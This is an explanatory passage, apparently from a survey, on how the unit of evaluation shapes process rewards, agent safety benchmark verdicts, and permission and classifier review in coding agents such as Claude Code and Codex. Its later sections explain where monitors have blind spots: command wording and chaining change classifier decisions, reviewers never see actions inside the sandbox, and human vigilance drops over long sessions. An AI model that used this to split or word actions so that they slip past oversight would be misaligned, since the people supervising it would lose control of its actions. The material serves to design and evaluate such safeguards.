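The method for combining the scores matters too. *VersaPRM* (2025) considers the lowest score, the last score and the average. Suppose three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6. Splitting the first into three steps that each score 0.9 raises the average from 0.80 to 0.84, while the lowest and last scores stay at 0.6. With averaging, correct but trivial steps can therefore offset a bad one.

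Using the lowest score avoids this but makes long solutions vulnerable to scoring errors. If each correct step has an independent 2% chance of wrongly getting a low score from the reward model, a correct solution with 10 steps has an 18% chance of getting at least one low score, and a correct solution with 50 steps has a 64% chance.

*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) divides reasoning into steps by a token budget instead of by sentences. It gives a step credit only if the step raises the model's confidence in the correct answer above its previous best. If confidence, measured as a log-probability, starts at −4 and is −1, −3 and −2 after three steps, the first step gets a credit of 3 and the others get none. Treated as a single step, the same reasoning gets a credit of only 2, because confidence isn't measured when it reaches −1. As with side-effect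 penalties on decreases, the total is the same however the reasoning is divided if confidence only rises or only falls.

Changing the step boundaries may not fix a weak scoring method. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports trying sentence boundaries, line breaks and explicit markup, and several ways of scoring the resulting steps. None of the process rewards gave a useful learning signal across three model sizes and two datasets. The researchers found that good rewards for individual steps were very hard to design and specific to each kind of problem, so the step boundaries were probably not the main obstacle.

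### Verdicts on actions and on whole runs

Safety benchmarks for agents often judge a whole run, or trajectory, by its individual actions. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate computers, human reviewers label a run safe only if every planning and tool-use step meets the safety criterion. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) classifies a run as unsafe if the agent carries out at least one violating action. Actions that the agent only proposed, or that a safeguard blocked, do not count.

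*BARC-Bench* (2026) uses the same rule but judges each action in light of the agent's permissions, the available evidence and the consequences. An agent that does something unsafe and then completes the task properly still fails. Three people reviewed 300 runs to check the automated judge. The reviewers agreed 93.3% of the time on average, and the judge's verdicts matched the majority's 90.0% of the time.

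A rule that counts a run as unsafe if any action in it is unsafe gives the same result however the actions are grouped, provided that a bundle counts as unsafe whenever any part of it does. The percentage of unsafe actions, however, changes with grouping. Suppose an agent deletes nine correct files and one wrong one. The run is unsafe whether the agent deletes each file in a separate call or all ten in one call, but 10% of the calls are unsafe in the first case and 100% in the second.

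Such benchmarks cannot measure how often verdicts on actions disagree with verdicts on whole runs, because they define the verdict on a run in terms of the verdicts on its actions. *ATBench* (2026) cannot measure this either, because it labels each run safe or unsafe but does not label individual steps. Measuring the disagreement rate would require one group of reviewers to judge actions separately and another to judge whole runs. Their verdicts could differ because individually harmless actions can combine to cause harm.

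*StepGuard* (2026) comes closer to measuring how often judgments of single steps disagree with judgments of whole runs. It trains a guard model on individual steps and also tests it on ATBench and another benchmark of whole runs. But the guard may get a run wrong because of an ordinary mistake about one step, rather than because the harm appears only across several, so its error rate doesn't measure that disagreement.

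Reviewers can disagree about which step contains a known error. *AgentAtlas* (2026) defines a step as one agent action plus the observation it returns, and asks models to find the first decision that introduced an unrecoverable error. Models were far more accurate when an answer one step away also counted as correct. One likely reason is that some models chose the observation that revealed the error instead of the correct answer, the decision that caused it.

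### When coding agents ask permission

Developers of coding agents have to decide what unit of action each permission request covers. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, its coding agent used to require approval by default for every file write and shell command, so users could not start a large task and walk away.

Permission rules now usually apply to units smaller than a tool call. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code splits a chain of commands into its parts and runs it without a prompt only if every part is allowed. Zed's *tool permissions* and CodeBuddy's *Permission Rules* describe the same approach for two other coding tools. OpenAI says its agent, Codex, also splits simple chains because one string can hide several actions. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Execution Policy Rules* (2026) explains that Codex checks a script as a single command if it cannot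 split it safely. When the parts of a chain get different verdicts, the strictest one applies.

A chain of commands can be unacceptable even when each command in it is approved. In Claude Code, changing to another folder within the project needs no prompt, and neither does a read-only command in git, a program that tracks versions of files. Chaining the two needs a prompt, because git can run programs stored in the new folder. The developers had to write in this exception to agglomeration by hand.

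In Claude Code's auto mode, by contrast, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user and treats a whole chain as one action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* bases this on the principle of judging an action's real-world impact instead of its wording. The difference makes sense because a rule that matches text needs short, recognizable pieces, but a model has to consider the pieces together to predict their effects.

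The number of checks for the ten log files varies as follows, if no earlier rule settles the matter. The last row uses Codex's Auto-review, in which a separate agent reviews only actions that would leave the sandbox, a restricted area where the main agent may work freely.

| Check | Ten calls | One call, ten chained commands | One call, one command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's permission rules | 10 | 10 | 1 |
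| Claude Code's classifier | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Codex's Auto-review, files inside the sandbox | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The wording of a command can still affect the classifier's decision. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, the classifier by default blocks an agent from deleting files in a shared temporary folder by pattern, such as all files older than a week, instead of by name. It also blocks certain deletions when it cannot determine which folder a variable refers to, and lifts the block if the agent writes out the exact path. Both wordings may delete the same files, but a reviewer can see which files will be deleted only when the command names them.

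Some units of review are larger than a single command. When Claude Code uses Code Mode, the classifier reviews the program once before it runs and does not review the tool calls inside it. When the agent delegates work to a helper agent, the classifier checks the assignment, each action and the finished work. Anthropic explains that the classifier has to check the assignment at the handover because, once delegated, it looks like a user's request. The classifier checks again at the end because something the helper read might have misled it, though a warning at that point cannot undo what the helper has already done.

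In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain that OpenAI reviews only actions that cross the sandbox boundary because frequent approval requests led users to approve commands they did not understand or to turn off the restrictions. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewing agent, which denied seven. Splitting work inside the sandbox creates no extra reviews, but Trębacz and colleagues caution that the reviewer never sees what happens there.

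People also review small and large units differently. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users may reject a plan because it takes the wrong approach to the work, so this difference does not prove that they judge safety better from a plan.

A controlled test commissioned by Anthropic gives stronger evidence about individual requests. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary requests. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, though they may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects. The classifier blocked 89%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, so splitting a task into more requests can make a person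 less likely to notice a dangerous one.
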